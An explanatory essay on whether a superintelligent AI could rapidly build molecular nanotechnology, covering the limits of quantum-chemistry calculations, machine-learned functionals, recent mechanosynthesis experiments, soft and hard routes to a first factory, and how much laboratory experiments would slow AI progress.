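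The main reply to people who say that quantum chemistry is too inaccurate for the job is that an engineer doesn't need to predict every reaction well. The engineer can choose among many reactions and use only those with wide margins. Pushing the molecules together widens the margins further by lowering the barrier to the intended reaction.

But wide margins shorten the list of usable reactions, and Smalley already thought it was very short. Pushing can also lower the barriers of unwanted reactions. A margin protects only against reactions the designer has thought of.

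### The case for the laboratory

The founder of a company trying to build molecular nanotechnology has argued in an online debate that no amount of calculation will replace experiments. The founder expects the technology to work, and bases this argument on experience with the software used for such calculations.

In the founder's experience, existing programs are far from precise enough to find tool movements that reliably build diamondoid. The simulations take days or weeks, and laboratory results often don't match them. The practical methods can have errors larger than the energy differences that determine which product forms. The founder also says, without giving details, that some of the tool reactions Freitas and Merkle had simulated went differently in the laboratory.

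Chemists have faster methods that replace parts of the quantum calculation with simple formulas, but they have to adjust those formulas to match measurements. AI systems that predict protein shapes could learn from hundreds of thousands of measured structures, but no such collection exists for diamondoid machine parts or the reactions that would make them. The founder therefore thinks that an AI could invent any number of models that agree with the published data, and would have no way to tell which was right without laboratory experiments.

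Some of the founder's claims go too far. The founder said that seventh-power methods cannot handle anything larger than a helium atom, but chemists have used them on many small molecules. The founder also said that DFT ignores exchange and correlation, but it approximates them. Although many functionals miss the weak attractions between molecules, chemists routinely add a correction. A third claim was that methods needing less computation cannot predict how silicon surfaces rearrange, but physicists reproduced the most famous of these rearrangements with DFT in the early 1990s.

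The founder also claimed it was provable that no faster method could cover every relevant case. When another participant asked for the proof, the founder gave examples of existing methods failing. Even a real proof might not matter much, because a designer doesn't need a method that works for every molecule. The participant suggested that a superintelligence could find restricted families of structures that follow simpler rules, invent better algorithms, or notice patterns in existing data that people have missed. The founder replied that engineers are already good at finding restricted families, and that there is too little data on these reactions for closer analysis to reveal much.

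They disagree less about moving parts than about the reactions that would make them. The founder accepts that if a gear or a rod is large, stiff and slow enough, no bonds form or break while it works. An engineer can then treat its atoms roughly as balls joined by springs, which takes little computing power to simulate, and AI could speed up this kind of design a great deal.

### Learning chemistry from expensive calculations

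Training data can come from calculations as well as measurements. Chemists can run the most accurate methods on small molecules, where the computation is feasible, and train a neural network on the results to make predictions for larger molecules.

Skala is the clearest example. Luise and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, trained it on about 400,000 energy differences, nearly all from methods at least as accurate as coupled cluster. Like other functionals, it calculates energy from the electron density. Its network also passes information between points around the same atom, which roughly halved its average error in their tests. It has only about 385,000 adjustable parameters, and its computing time still grows as the cube of the system's size. Across 55 sets of test problems, it had a lower overall error than the best hybrid functional in the comparison, and it improved as the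 researchers added more varied data.

Skala is still weak in areas that matter for mechanosynthesis. On 183 ordinary small molecules, its average error in the energy needed to separate a molecule into its atoms was 0.04 eV. Adding 17 molecules whose electrons are unusually strongly entangled raised the average to 0.053 eV, so the error on those 17 must have averaged about 0.2 eV. Skala's training data included no such cases. Electrons often become entangled in this way when a bond is halfway to breaking, as happens in every mechanosynthesis step. All the functionals also did badly on charged pairs of atoms or molecules at stretched distances, where DFT wrongly treats an electron as repelling itself. Skala's average error there was 0.55 eV, compared with 0.38 eV for the best hybrid.

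Solids are a further test of Skala, which was trained only on molecules and single atoms. *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K* (Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues, 2026) applied it to crystals without retraining it. For 13 forms of ice, its energies differed from a high-accuracy reference by about 0.012 eV per molecule on average. But on a benchmark of crystal dimensions, it consistently underestimated the spacing between atoms, a sign that it binds them too tightly. Ice consists of separate molecules that attract each other weakly, so it resembles the training data more than diamond or silicon does. This is some evidence for both sides, because Skala's accuracy carried over surprisingly well to one kind of solid and less well to solids that were less like its training data.

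Another type of model, the learned interatomic potential, is trained on millions of DFT results to predict the energy and forces from the positions of the atoms, without modeling the electrons. According to *FragmentFlow* (2026), a paper on finding transition states in large molecules, one such model calculates an energy in seconds, while traditional methods need several hours.

*Reliable and Efficient Automated Transition-State Searches with Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Marks, Vandezande and Gomes, 2026) tested whether these models can find transition states. For 58 reactions, each of several models traced a path from the starting materials to the product. A DFT calculation then refined the highest point on the path and checked that it was a true transition state. The best model, MACE-OMol25, found the right transition state 96.6 percent of the time. On small organic molecules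 it needed fewer than four DFT steps per reaction, a reduction of 94 to 96 percent. The model's training set, Open Molecules 2025, contains about 100 million DFT results.

This large saving would let an AI screen far more candidate reactions. But the test measured agreement with DFT, and a model trained on DFT inherits its errors. The functional used for Open Molecules 2025 is one of the better ones, with an average error of about 0.06 eV on the standard barriers. Even a model that reproduced it perfectly would typically get a reaction's rate wrong by a factor of about nine at room temperature.

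Learned potentials can also fail badly on unfamiliar arrangements of atoms. *Are Universal Potentials Ready for Alkali-Ion Battery Kinetics?* (2026) describes tests on ions moving through solid battery materials. In some runs the forces grew out of control. In others, the predicted top of the energy barrier was lower than one of its ends, which is impossible. Models trained mainly on atoms near their resting positions failed more often. MatterSim, which was trained on a much larger and more varied set, never failed in this way. Better data can therefore fix much of the problem, but someone first has to calculate it for the relevant structures, which for diamondoid machines are strained surfaces with missing atoms and a reactive molecule pressed against them.

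Neural-network wavefunctions need no reference data. The network represents the full arrangement of the electrons, in place of an enormous table of numbers. Apart from sampling noise, an approximate description never has less energy than the true one, so a computer can keep adjusting the network to lower the energy without overshooting. FermiNet, which DeepMind published in 2020, handled molecules of up to 30 electrons. The computation in each round of adjustment grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of electrons, so a molecule with 185 electrons would take about 1,400 times as much per round. Later versions are faster. These methods are probably most useful for checking faster methods, especially when bonds are breaking and ordinary coupled cluster is also unreliable.

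### How good AI is at the physics

These calculations also take skill. Someone has to choose a method, set up the model, write the code and notice when an answer makes no sense. AI now does much of this as well as experts do.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. AI agents got no hints but could search the literature and write programs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49, for less than $3 each on average, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Four of the problems were about electronic structure, the field that includes DFT. The researchers initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but found that the errors were in the experts' solutions. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) also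 had experts re-grade AI answers. They found that some evaluations were broken and that the leading models were close to the top score on the main physics benchmarks.

The problems in *TheoPhysEval* require applying known techniques to new cases. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics but have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. In their experience, agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at changing direction when a problem is too hard.

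The one problem Astra missed was an inverse problem, in which it had to find an equation that would produce a given curve. Designing a molecular machine is also an inverse problem, since the designer knows the desired behaviour and has to find a structure that produces it. But one loosely worded question is weak evidence of how well AI could design such machines.

The size of the calculations matters more, because each agent worked on a small rented computer with two processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. The test measured whether an AI can set up and finish a calculation, and has little bearing on calculations that would take a supercomputer. An AI with this skill removes the shortage of experts, and thousands of copies could screen reactions at the same time. Each copy's calculations would still cost money and contain the errors of DFT, unless it also found a better method. People have already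 improved the methods with machine learning, as in Skala, and an AI that does research well could probably take this further.

### Calculation against experiment

CBN Nano's experiments are a rare chance to compare calculations of mechanosynthesis with actual results. When the operators pull the tool away from the build site, the carbon pair is bonded to both the tool's germanium and the site's silicon, so one of those bonds has to break.

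Cowie and colleagues used small stand-in molecules to calculate the strength of each bond, and got 5.200 eV for germanium–carbon and 5.139 eV for silicon–carbon. The slightly weaker silicon bond suggests that the tool should keep its carbon, but in the experiments the germanium bond usually broke and the carbon stayed on the silicon. Blue and colleagues, at the same company, got 5.213 and 5.184 eV for the same two bonds, and wrote that the small difference made the product hard to predict. Their gap was about half the size of Cowie's, so the details of the calculation affect the result about as much as the difference between the bonds does.

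The company's results fit the idea that calculation works when the margins are wide.

| Step | What the calculated energies favour | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tool pulls a hydrogen atom off silicon | Hydrogen moves to the tool, by about 2 eV | It moved in 27 of 28 trials |
| All-carbon tool touches bare silicon | Tool keeps its carbon, by about 0.30 eV | It kept its carbon in all 163 trials |
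| Germanium tool touches bare silicon | Tool keeps its carbon, by 0.03 eV | It left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 trials |
| Germanium tool touches prepared, hydrogen-coated silicon | Tool keeps its carbon, by 0.06 eV | It placed its carbon as intended in 327 of 351 trials |

Heat can't explain the last two rows. At 4 kelvin, kT is only about 0.0003 eV, so even a gap of 0.03 eV is about 80 times larger. If the two bond energies were correct and nothing else mattered, the tool would have kept its carbon almost every time. Either the energies are off by a few hundredths of an electronvolt, which is normal for DFT, or the outcome depends on how the strained bonds pull on each other as the tool moves away, and probably both are true.

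Comparing two bonds also leaves out other outcomes. For example, the tool can tear out a silicon atom, because the three bonds holding it are weaker and can break one after another. The calculated strengths of the two competing bonds are nearly the same with and without the hydrogen coating, so comparing them would not predict that preparing the surface raises the yield so much.

Cowie and colleagues then simulated the whole movement of the two surfaces together and apart, using DFT for the atoms close to the reaction and a faster method for the rest. In the simulation, the germanium bond broke and the carbon pair ended up where the microscope images show it. A similar simulation gave the right product for the four-carbon chain, and neither simulation needed a seventh-power method.

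Other results also support the view that AI could design these reactions. The calculations identified one competing reaction, in which the approaching tool would take a nearby hydrogen atom, and this was one of the most common faults in the experiments. Blue and colleagues also used calculated bond energies to guide the redesign of their tool to remove silicon. The new tool did so every time, though its shorter legs may be part of the reason.

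A sceptic can answer that the main text on the carbon steps doesn't say whether the simulations came before the experiments. Explaining a known result is weaker evidence than predicting it, because researchers can keep adjusting a model until it matches the result. The published simulation also shows only one of several ways the tool's legs could attach to the silicon. The team cannot yet choose between two explanations for the one wrong carbon structure that kept recurring.

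The results weaken the strongest claims on both sides. The founder's claim that today's programs are nowhere near good enough looks too pessimistic for a cold, stiff, carefully prepared surface, where ordinary DFT gave the right product for two new reactions. But predicting the main product is much easier than predicting how often something else will happen. Neither paper's main text gives a calculated yield to compare with the measured ones. A designer could have learned from the simulations that the four steps could work, but not that the last would fail about one time in six. The designer of a machine that can tolerate one error in 10⁸ steps most needs to calculate the rare failures.

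## How could a first factory be built with today's tools?

An AI with a perfect design would still have to make the first machine. A molecular factory could make the parts for another one, but nobody has one to start with. Toolmakers solved a similar problem in the nineteenth century by bootstrapping. They scraped flat surfaces and cut accurate screws by hand, built lathes around them, and used those lathes to cut better screws than anyone could cut by hand.

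A first factory can be built with today's tools only if a crude tool can do something useful. A poor lathe still cuts metal, but an arm made of protein is too soft to place small reactive molecules reliably. Most people who have planned a first machine would therefore make its job easier by having it handle bigger pieces.

Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing Architectures Report* (2023) came out of a workshop of chemists, physicists and engineers. Most of them wanted to build with blocks a few nanometres wide, because chemists can design blocks of this size to bond only to chosen partners. Such blocks can float in water at room temperature without reacting with everything they meet, and they don't have to be held as steady as single atoms do. They also drift to the machine through the water, whereas in a vacuum an arm has to find each piece, grip it hard enough to pull it loose,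 carry it a long way relative to its size and then let go.

Researchers call this the soft path. The hard path uses microscopes to work directly on hard surfaces. The foundation Open Philanthropy interviewed five people about the field and found that Drexler, Jones and the neurotechnology researcher Adam Marblestone favoured the soft path, while Moriarty was keener on the hard one.

### Proteins

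Yudkowsky's scenario uses protein design, the oldest soft route. In 1981, Drexler argued that learning to design proteins would lead to molecular machinery that could position reactive groups precisely.

Designers first choose a sequence of amino acids that should fold into the shape they want, order the gene for it and let bacteria make the protein. Several of these proteins join to form a device. Some hold or move the others, and some are enzymes that make molecules from the surrounding liquid react. The enzymes build parts from something sturdier than protein, and those parts go into a second, more precise device. In the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say genes could almost certainly encode tiny actuators able to handle individual atoms.

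AI has made it much easier to design a protein with a given shape. Researchers once had to test thousands of candidates to find a protein that would bind to a chosen target. In 2023, David Baker's group at the University of Washington published an AI system called RFdiffusion, and about one in five of its designs bound to their targets. For BindCraft, a program published in 2025, the success rate was 10 to 100 percent, depending on the target.

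Baker's group has also designed proteins that fit together into larger structures. In 2025 it reported more than 20 kinds of cages, sheets and crystals, with 10 to 50 percent of designs forming as planned. Moving parts are less advanced. In 2022 the group made protein rings that turn on protein axles. Heat turns the rings back and forth at random, and they have no motor to drive them one way.

These success rates determine how many proteins have to be tested. The workshop suggested a machine with about 30 different protein parts as a useful demonstration, roughly the number in a bacterium's swimming tail. If one design in five works and the AI orders one version of each part, the chance that all 30 work is about one in 10²¹. If it orders 29 versions of each, or 870 proteins, it has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one working version of every part. Tests then have to identify the working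 versions, and parts that work alone may not work together. A much better designer could avoid most of this testing. If 98 percent of its designs worked, ordering one version of each part would give a slightly better than even chance that all 30 work.

Enzymes are harder to design than proteins that only grip other molecules, because an enzyme has to hold a molecule correctly through every stage of a reaction. Biochemists rate enzymes by catalytic efficiency, which measures how fast they work when the molecule they act on is scarce. On the usual scale, a typical natural enzyme scores about 100,000, and the best score hundreds of millions. In 2025 Sarel Fleishman's group in Israel reported a computer-designed enzyme that scored 12,700 without tuning in the laboratory, about a hundred times better than earlier ones. One more designed change took it past 100,000. The same year, Baker's group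 reached 220,000 with an enzyme that uses water to split ester bonds.

The best designed enzymes therefore match an average natural enzyme but fall hundreds or thousands of times short of the best natural ones. Fleishman's and Baker's groups also both chose easy reactions. Fleishman's enzyme carries out a one-step reaction that chemists use as a test, and Baker's splits esters that break easily.

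AI enzyme design also relies heavily on natural examples. In *De novo generation of functional terpene synthases using TpsGPT*, Ramanathan, Bushuiev and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 79,000 natural terpene synthases, a family of enzymes whose products include the starting material for the cancer drug Taxol. The model generated 28,000 new sequences, and seven passed every computer check. Several of these checks compare a candidate with known enzymes, so they would help little with a reaction that no known enzyme performs. Researchers are still working out how well any computed score can identify the designs that will work, a question examined in *Do in-silico metrics filter designed enzymes for catalysis?* (2026).

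Building diamondoid would be a new reaction of this kind. *General Multimodal Protein Design Enables DNA-Encoding of Chemistry* (April 2026) describes enzymes designed from scratch for reactions unknown in nature as "largely unrealized" and introduces an AI method meant to design them. The method generates a protein's sequence and shape together, whereas most laboratory-tested methods determine the shape first. *Emyx* (2026) presents another system that generates every atom of a protein, including the side groups that carry out an enzyme's chemistry.

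A first machine could be slow, because an enzyme that carried out one reaction a second would perform 86,000 a day, and trillions of copies could work at once. The missing piece is an enzyme, or a device containing one, that adds small pieces to a stiff solid at places set by instructions. The enzymes that make wood and bone don't do this, and nobody has designed one that does. Such an enzyme or device would also have to work in water, which would react with the most useful carbon tools.

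*Drexler's Nanotech Software*, an online account of the launch of a free design program, drew a different objection from a reader, who argues that the field needs to explain why engineered proteins never took over ordinary industry, where companies make hydrogen with iridium-based equipment and have stopped talking about engineered enzymes. Durability and cost probably explain much of this. An industrial catalyst has to compete for years, but a first molecular machine might only have to work for an afternoon, so the objection is weaker against a first factory than against a protein-based economy.

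### DNA frames and arms

DNA is easier to design with than protein because its four letters pair by a simple rule, A with T and C with G. In DNA origami, hundreds of short strands fold one long strand, usually taken from a virus, by binding to chosen stretches of it. Each short strand ends up in a known place, so a chemist can attach a protein or another molecule there. The plans in *Productive Nanosystems* (2007), a technology roadmap from Battelle and Foresight Nanotech Institute, relied on DNA frames of about a million atoms, each with around 1,000 such attachment points.

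According to Foresight Institute's *Scaffolded DNA origami improvements advance DNA nanotechnology*, the length of the viral strand limits how large a frame can be, and the short strands are expensive. William Shih's group at Harvard got round the size limit with crisscross assembly, which weaves together rods made of origami. Each rod crosses many others and tends to fall off unless enough of the crossings match. In 2023 the group reported structures about two micrometres wide, with more than 1,000 different rods.

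Shih and others at the Foresight workshop proposed using such a sheet as a breadboard for assembling blocks. The blocks settle on the sheet's crossings, 14 nanometres apart, which is too far for them to react. A change in the liquid then folds the sheet like an accordion, bringing the blocks close enough to bond. The sheet opens again and the finished piece comes off. Assembling a sheet takes minutes to hours, but trillions of blocks could go through the process at once. The proposal leaves open how blocks would bond in the direction the sheet doesn't fold, and how to separate the products from the sheets.

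*A DNA molecular printer capable of programmable positioning and patterning* describes the nearest thing to a working machine on this route. A DNA bridge moves along two rails, and a sleeve carrying a write head slides along the bridge. Researchers add particular short DNA strands to the liquid to move the head to a chosen place, and they can also move it back. There the head speeds up a swap of DNA strands that changes one pixel on a DNA canvas. The US Department of Energy's *DNA Strand Displacement Driven Molecular Additive Manufacturing* describes a project to develop such a printer, with a target of filling more than 80 percent of the intended sites. At 80 percent, a ten-pixel pattern would be complete about one time in nine.

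DNA frames can be surprisingly exact. In *Using DNA nanotechnology to position molecules with atomic precision*, Lewis reports that one group used DNA origami to set the positions of two molecules with atomic resolution. This result covers only molecules already attached to the frame, and a soft frame still fluctuates around its average position.

Nobody has used a DNA arm to bond small molecules into a solid. The printer makes DNA with some strands exchanged, held together by weak base pairing. The 2007 roadmap proposed to get further by using DNA only as the frame. Proteins would bind to specific sites on the frame and hold working parts made from whatever material suited the job.

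### Synthetic machines and rigid chains

Chemists can also make molecular machines without borrowing parts from biology. David Leigh's group in Manchester published one in 2013 that works a little like a ribosome. A ring moves along a rod carrying three amino acids in order, picking up each one and adding it to a growing chain. About 10¹⁸ copies working in parallel made a few milligrams of product. Each amino acid took roughly half a day, while a bacterial ribosome adds about 20 a second. The rod is both the instructions and the raw material, so the machine uses up its instructions as it runs, and a new product requires a newly made rod.

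In 2017 the group described a more versatile machine. Its swinging arm holds a molecule next to one of two reactive sites, and chemists can set which site the arm uses at each stage. By changing these settings, they made each of four versions of a product from the same ingredients. This is programmed positional chemistry, though the machine's design fixes the options and the product is a single small molecule.

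Christian Schafmeister, a chemist at Temple University, works on the building material. Protein folding is so hard to control because the chain can swivel between its links. Schafmeister's blocks join by two bonds instead of one, which makes a stiff ladder called a spiroligomer. The order of the blocks determines its shape, so it never has to fold. He contributed "A Path to a Second Generation Nanotechnology" to the working papers that Foresight Institute (2007) published with the roadmap.

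At the 2023 workshop, Schafmeister and others proposed a printer that would join such blocks in water:

1. Liquid containing many copies of one block flows past a probe, and one copy sticks to the probe's tip through a small adapter.
2. The probe carries the block to its place and holds it there until it bonds to its neighbours. Fresh liquid washes the spare copies away.
3. The probe pulls back. The adapter grips the probe more tightly than it grips the block, so it comes away from the block.
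4. A voltage loosens the adapter from the probe, and the next liquid flows in.

Because the adapter fixes which way the block faces, the probe needs to control only the block's position. The workshop participants expected the probe to wait at each step for tens of half-lives of the bonding reaction. After one half-life there is a 50 percent chance that the block has bonded, and after 20 the chance that it hasn't is about one in a million. Operators could catch the remaining failures by fitting an imaging probe to the tip after each block and trying again if the site was empty.

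Schafmeister first proposed such printers in 2007. The 2023 report discusses what had changed since then to make the idea feasible. The next step it gives is to show that a team can make and position the blocks, so even the first cycle of this route had not yet been carried out.

### Straight to carbon

The hard path skips the soft stages and uses a microscope to build a stiff machine. For years it looked less promising than the other routes. The 2023 workshop report says that manufacturing by manipulating individual atoms "remains unrealized". In 2026, CBN Nano's carbon experiments put the hard path ahead of the others in controlling single bonds.

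The plan is for the microscope to make only a few machines, which would then make others much faster, so the builders would never need millions of microscopes. The plan therefore depends on how small a useful first machine can be. Drexler's simplest assembler has 20 million atoms, and placing them two at a time, at five minutes a step, would take 95 years. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement mentions a much smaller target, an arm drawn atom by atom with only 2,596 atoms. It is similar to an earlier, rougher sketch in *Nanosystems* of an arm with millions of atoms that could move and turn in every direction. Building the smaller arm would take about 1,300 steps, or four and a half days at the same pace if every step worked. The arm would be only part of an assembler, and would need power, control signals and a supply of loaded tools from outside.

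The machine also has to make its own tools. In 2008 Freitas and Merkle published a design for nine molecular tools, made only of hydrogen, carbon and germanium, and calculated that together they could build diamond and copies of themselves. They used density functional theory to analyze more than 300 reaction steps and a similar number of unwanted side reactions. This is the most complete answer anyone has given to the bootstrapping problem at the level of chemistry, but it is entirely theoretical and assumes a vacuum and a microscope to move the tools.

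The hard path still lacks a separate, moving diamondoid part. Starting from the short carbon chains of Cowie and colleagues, a builder would have to close rings, build upwards, free the part from the silicon and show that it works. The first arm would come after that.

### How Drexler's route changed

Drexler has always proposed starting with soft machines, but he has changed his mind about what they should do. In 2007 he was one of the three technical leaders of the roadmap, which he described in *Nanotechnology roadmap published* (2007) as the first broad effort to work out how existing laboratory techniques could be extended step by step. It recommended work on microscopes as well as on DNA and proteins, and divided progress into three stages: first ribosomes, DNA origami and microscopes, then artificial machines working in liquid, and finally machines working without any liquid. The roadmap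 warned that the path was "apt to be a long one".

In *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks*, Drexler (2015) proposes a first machine, a box 50 to 100 nanometres wide that assembles itself from proteins, DNA or both. Inside, one slider carries a tool and another carries the workpiece. Hundreds of light-sensitive molecules line each sliding surface, and flashes of coloured light change their shape, which moves the slider by one step. The motor keeps working even if many of these molecules fail, because the slider responds to all of them together.

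Drexler's slide "Solving problems by avoiding them" explains a method in which the tool activates sites on the workpiece without picking anything up. It moves between the sites that need one kind of block and activates each, for instance by removing a chemical cap. Liquid containing that block then flows in, and the blocks bond at the activated sites. The cycle repeats with the next kind of block.

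Drexler calculated that the design needs surprisingly little stiffness. With sites a nanometre apart and a stiffness of 0.25 N/m, the tool's typical wobble is 0.13 nanometres, so it would have to stray about eight times that far to activate the neighbouring site. Straying that far takes about 30 times the thermal energy kT, and he put the chance below one in 10¹⁴. The estimate assumes that the tool acts only on a site it touches. If it could activate a neighbour from halfway, the error rate would rise to about one in 2,000. The same box aimed at the bonding sites of a diamond surface, which are a quarter of a nanometre apart, would miss more often than it hit.

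Drexler tentatively suggested that such printers might make their own weight in product every day. To do this, a printer 100 nanometres wide, which weighs about as much as 800,000 blocks, would have to add around nine blocks a second. If the liquid changed every ten seconds, the tool would have to activate about 90 sites between changes. A motor taking a thousand steps a second could probably do that.

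According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler said the printers would make more capable devices, which would eventually lead to dry factories that work with hard materials. He acknowledged that the first printers would be too soft to position small molecules, and he expected their early products to matter less than ordinary work in synthetic biology.

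Drexler's later essay, *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, returns to the protein path of 1981. He writes that protein design held back the field for 40 years and that AI has removed the obstacle. But he says the chain of developments "remains long", running from engineering systems of proteins through several more generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the bottleneck and AI to set the pace. He also advises readers to set the prospect aside for most purposes, because AI-driven advances in robotics, production and research would have broadly similar effects.

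Drexler and Yudkowsky therefore agree on the starting point and on the importance of design, but they disagree about how much must be done to get from that starting point to a first factory. Yudkowsky's one-week scenario requires each generation to work almost as soon as the AI designs it.

### From soft parts to hard machines

In the 2015 interview, Drexler pointed out that soft machines are hard to design but easy to make, because cells and DNA suppliers already do the work. Hard machines are simple to design, since stiff parts behave predictably, but nobody can make them yet. This is why the middle of the soft path is so hard, and why a brilliant designer helps most at the soft end. Further along, a better design helps only if the previous generation of machines can build it.

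Machines have to be stiffer to place smaller pieces. For the same error rate, the stiffness needed is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between sites, so halving the distance takes four times the stiffness. Drexler's printer would need 4 N/m instead of 0.25 N/m to work at the spacing of a diamond surface, and more if the tool could react at a neighboring site after straying only halfway to it. A thicker protein frame is stiffer, but the few atoms that hold the reactive molecule cannot be thickened, and their flexibility adds to the frame's. At some point the tip has to be made of something stiffer than protein.

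The machines also have to stop relying on water. Water carries the blocks, turns them until they fit and washes away the waste, and a dry machine has to do all of this mechanically. Drexler suggested a gradual transition, in which a machine would first control where a molecule goes and let random motion turn it the right way, and designers could use less liquid as mechanical transport improved. He advised keeping the liquid for as long as possible. He had not written much about this transition, and Jones doubted that hard systems could be developed from soft ones.

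Drexler's 2015 list of early products includes sturdy catalysts that behave like enzymes but work without water. A printer that could make these from blocks a nanometre wide might supply the tools for a machine that handles much smaller molecules. The routes can also be combined. The 2007 roadmap recommended attaching DNA frames to surfaces patterned with a microscope, which would give a soft machine a hard base whose structure is exactly known. There are far more such combinations than people have had time to consider, and a superintelligence could search many of them.

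No laboratory has yet used soft, self-assembled parts to build a machine that does general mechanosynthesis, which means bonding many kinds of small molecules into a stiff product at places set by instructions. Leigh's arm controls which reactions happen on one molecule, the DNA printer swaps strands, and CBN Nano's tools work only when held by an instrument billions of times their size. Without an example to go by, nobody knows how many generations of machines it would take to get there, and each generation has to work before it can build the next.

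## How much would experiments slow AI down?

An AI would need only a handful of rounds of laboratory experiments to build a first factory if every machine along the way worked on the first attempt, but it might need hundreds if it had to correct each machine many times. People who expect molecular manufacturing within weeks of superintelligence and people who expect it decades later can agree that such an AI would think very fast, but they disagree about how many rounds it would still need and how long each would take.

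### A simple model of the delay

Suppose that people working at their normal pace would take 30 years to develop molecular manufacturing. They would spend 18 of those years thinking, which includes calculation, design and planning, and 12 on experiments. (The figures are only for illustration.) If an AI did the thinking *a* times faster and the experiments *b* times faster, the programme would take

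18/*a* + 12/*b* years.

| Thinking | Experiments | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times faster | no faster | 12.2 years |
| 10,000 times faster | no faster | 12.0 years |
| 1,000,000 times faster | no faster | 12.0 years |
| 10,000 times faster | 10 times faster | 1.2 years |
| 10,000 times faster | 100 times faster | about 6 weeks |
| 10,000 times faster | 700 times faster | 1 week |

If an AI thinks 10,000 times faster than people, the thinking takes 16 hours, but the experiments still take 12 years. The total times in the first three rows differ by only about two months, so thinking a million times faster than people instead of a hundred times faster saves little time unless the experiments speed up too.

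Computer designers call this Amdahl's law. The total speed-up can't exceed one divided by the share that stays slow, however fast the rest becomes. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) applied the same reasoning to whole sciences. He guessed that thinking and routine mathematical labour make up about 90 percent of the bottleneck in pure mathematics, so AI could plausibly speed it up tenfold. If thinking makes up 60 percent, as in the model above, the limit is 2.5 times.

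The result depends heavily on how much of the 30 years experiments take. If they took only 3 years, doing them ten times faster would bring the total below four months. If they took 25, the total would be two and a half years.

The experiments can be divided into rounds. In each round, someone makes samples, runs tests and reads the results, and the next round builds on what they learned. Twelve years could fit about 150 monthly rounds or about 600 weekly ones.

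| Rounds, one after another | A day each | A week each | A month each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 days | 10 weeks | 10 months |
| 50 | 7 weeks | 1 year | 4 years |
| 150 | 5 months | 3 years | 12 years |
| 600 | 20 months | 11.5 years | 50 years |

Tests that don't depend on each other's results can run in the same round, so adding laboratories reduces the number of rounds. But it can't reduce that number below the number of tests in the longest chain where each test depends on the one before.

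### Thinking in place of testing

People who expect a fast outcome think a superintelligence would need far fewer rounds of experiments than human scientists. At the speed Yudkowsky and Soares assume, an AI waiting a week for a parcel could spend the equivalent of about 190 years thinking about its last result.

A participant in the discussion of *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance*, an essay critical of Yudkowsky, explains how thinking could replace tests. People make many mistakes in reasoning, so they have to keep checking their ideas against the world. A mind that made far fewer mistakes could follow a long argument without testing every step. It could combine many weak, noisy clues into strong evidence and check its methods by seeing whether they reproduced existing measurements.

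Choosing better tests could reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose a reaction goes wrong and there are a million possible explanations. Finding the right one takes 20 yes-or-no tests if each rules out half of the remaining explanations, but about 130 if each rules out only a tenth. Someone who could plan all 20 tests in advance could run them in a single round. A microscope image contains much more information than a yes or a no, so using images could reduce the number of tests further.

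An AI could also choose designs that need less testing. The same participant quotes Drexler's book *Radical Abundance*, which points out that engineers built bridges long before anyone could calculate the stresses in them. They made the bridges stronger than necessary. An AI could similarly choose reactions with wide margins, add backups and pursue several routes at once. Another participant argues that only the basic parts need detailed physics. Once engineers have carefully simulated how a transistor behaves, they can design a circuit of thousands without repeating that work.

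Yudkowsky replied to the essay that in 2008 he had considered protein folding the hardest step in his scenario, and had claimed only that a superintelligence could choose special proteins that fold predictably. AlphaFold 2 went further, predicting the structures of natural proteins in general without a superintelligence. He thinks the essay's reasoning would also have ruled this out in 2008.

AlphaFold is good evidence that AI can get more out of existing data than experts expect. But it was fast because other people had already done half a century of experiments. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 measured protein structures, which laboratories had been adding to a public database since 1971. By contrast, the published record of carbon mechanosynthesis covers several hundred attempts, all on silicon and all from one company.

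### Surprises, deliveries and hidden faults

titotal's 2023 investigation compares science with the board game Go. An AI learning Go can play a hundred thousand games a minute. An AI learning to build molecular machines has to wait while people order parts, prepare samples and maintain equipment. A fully robotic laboratory might remove much of this waiting, but someone would have to build it first, and without the help of molecular manufacturing.

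titotal also argues that practical engineering consists largely of working out why the last experiment failed. The reason may be something as ordinary as a colleague who has been contaminating the samples. This is the weak point of the 20 well-chosen tests, because they work only if the true explanation is among the million on the list. titotal's main example is Moriarty's diamond project, which never got past the problem of imaging the surface.

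titotal guessed that molecular manufacturing would take at least another 60 years at the 2023 rate of research, if it was possible at all. That now looks too pessimistic about the rate. titotal judged it from published work and called the field fairly dead, but CBN Nano already held a patent on its method. Three years later the company placed pairs of carbon atoms on silicon, a step much like the one titotal described as having turned out too hard. The argument about surprises has held up better, since the company still can't explain the one wrong carbon structure that kept recurring.

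Some of titotal's readers thought a study of near-term human research revealed little about what a superintelligence could do. For most of the argument, titotal had assumed that there would be no sudden explosion in AI abilities. Other readers noted that quantum chemistry calculations lasting weeks or months would be little obstacle to an AI that could wait for the results.

In *Contra EY*, written a week after Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a blogger tries to measure the delay from history. People have built some impressive things very quickly. Lockheed Martin designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days, and Moderna made the first batch of its COVID vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. The blogger objects that these projects relied on decades of earlier work. Entirely new technologies took much longer:

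- The Wright brothers needed 4 years to build a working aeroplane, and mass production came 23 years after that.
- mRNA vaccines took 36 years from the first synthesis to mass production.
- LEDs took at least 30 years to become useful for commercial lighting.

The blogger concludes that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could do without human labour, however clever it was.

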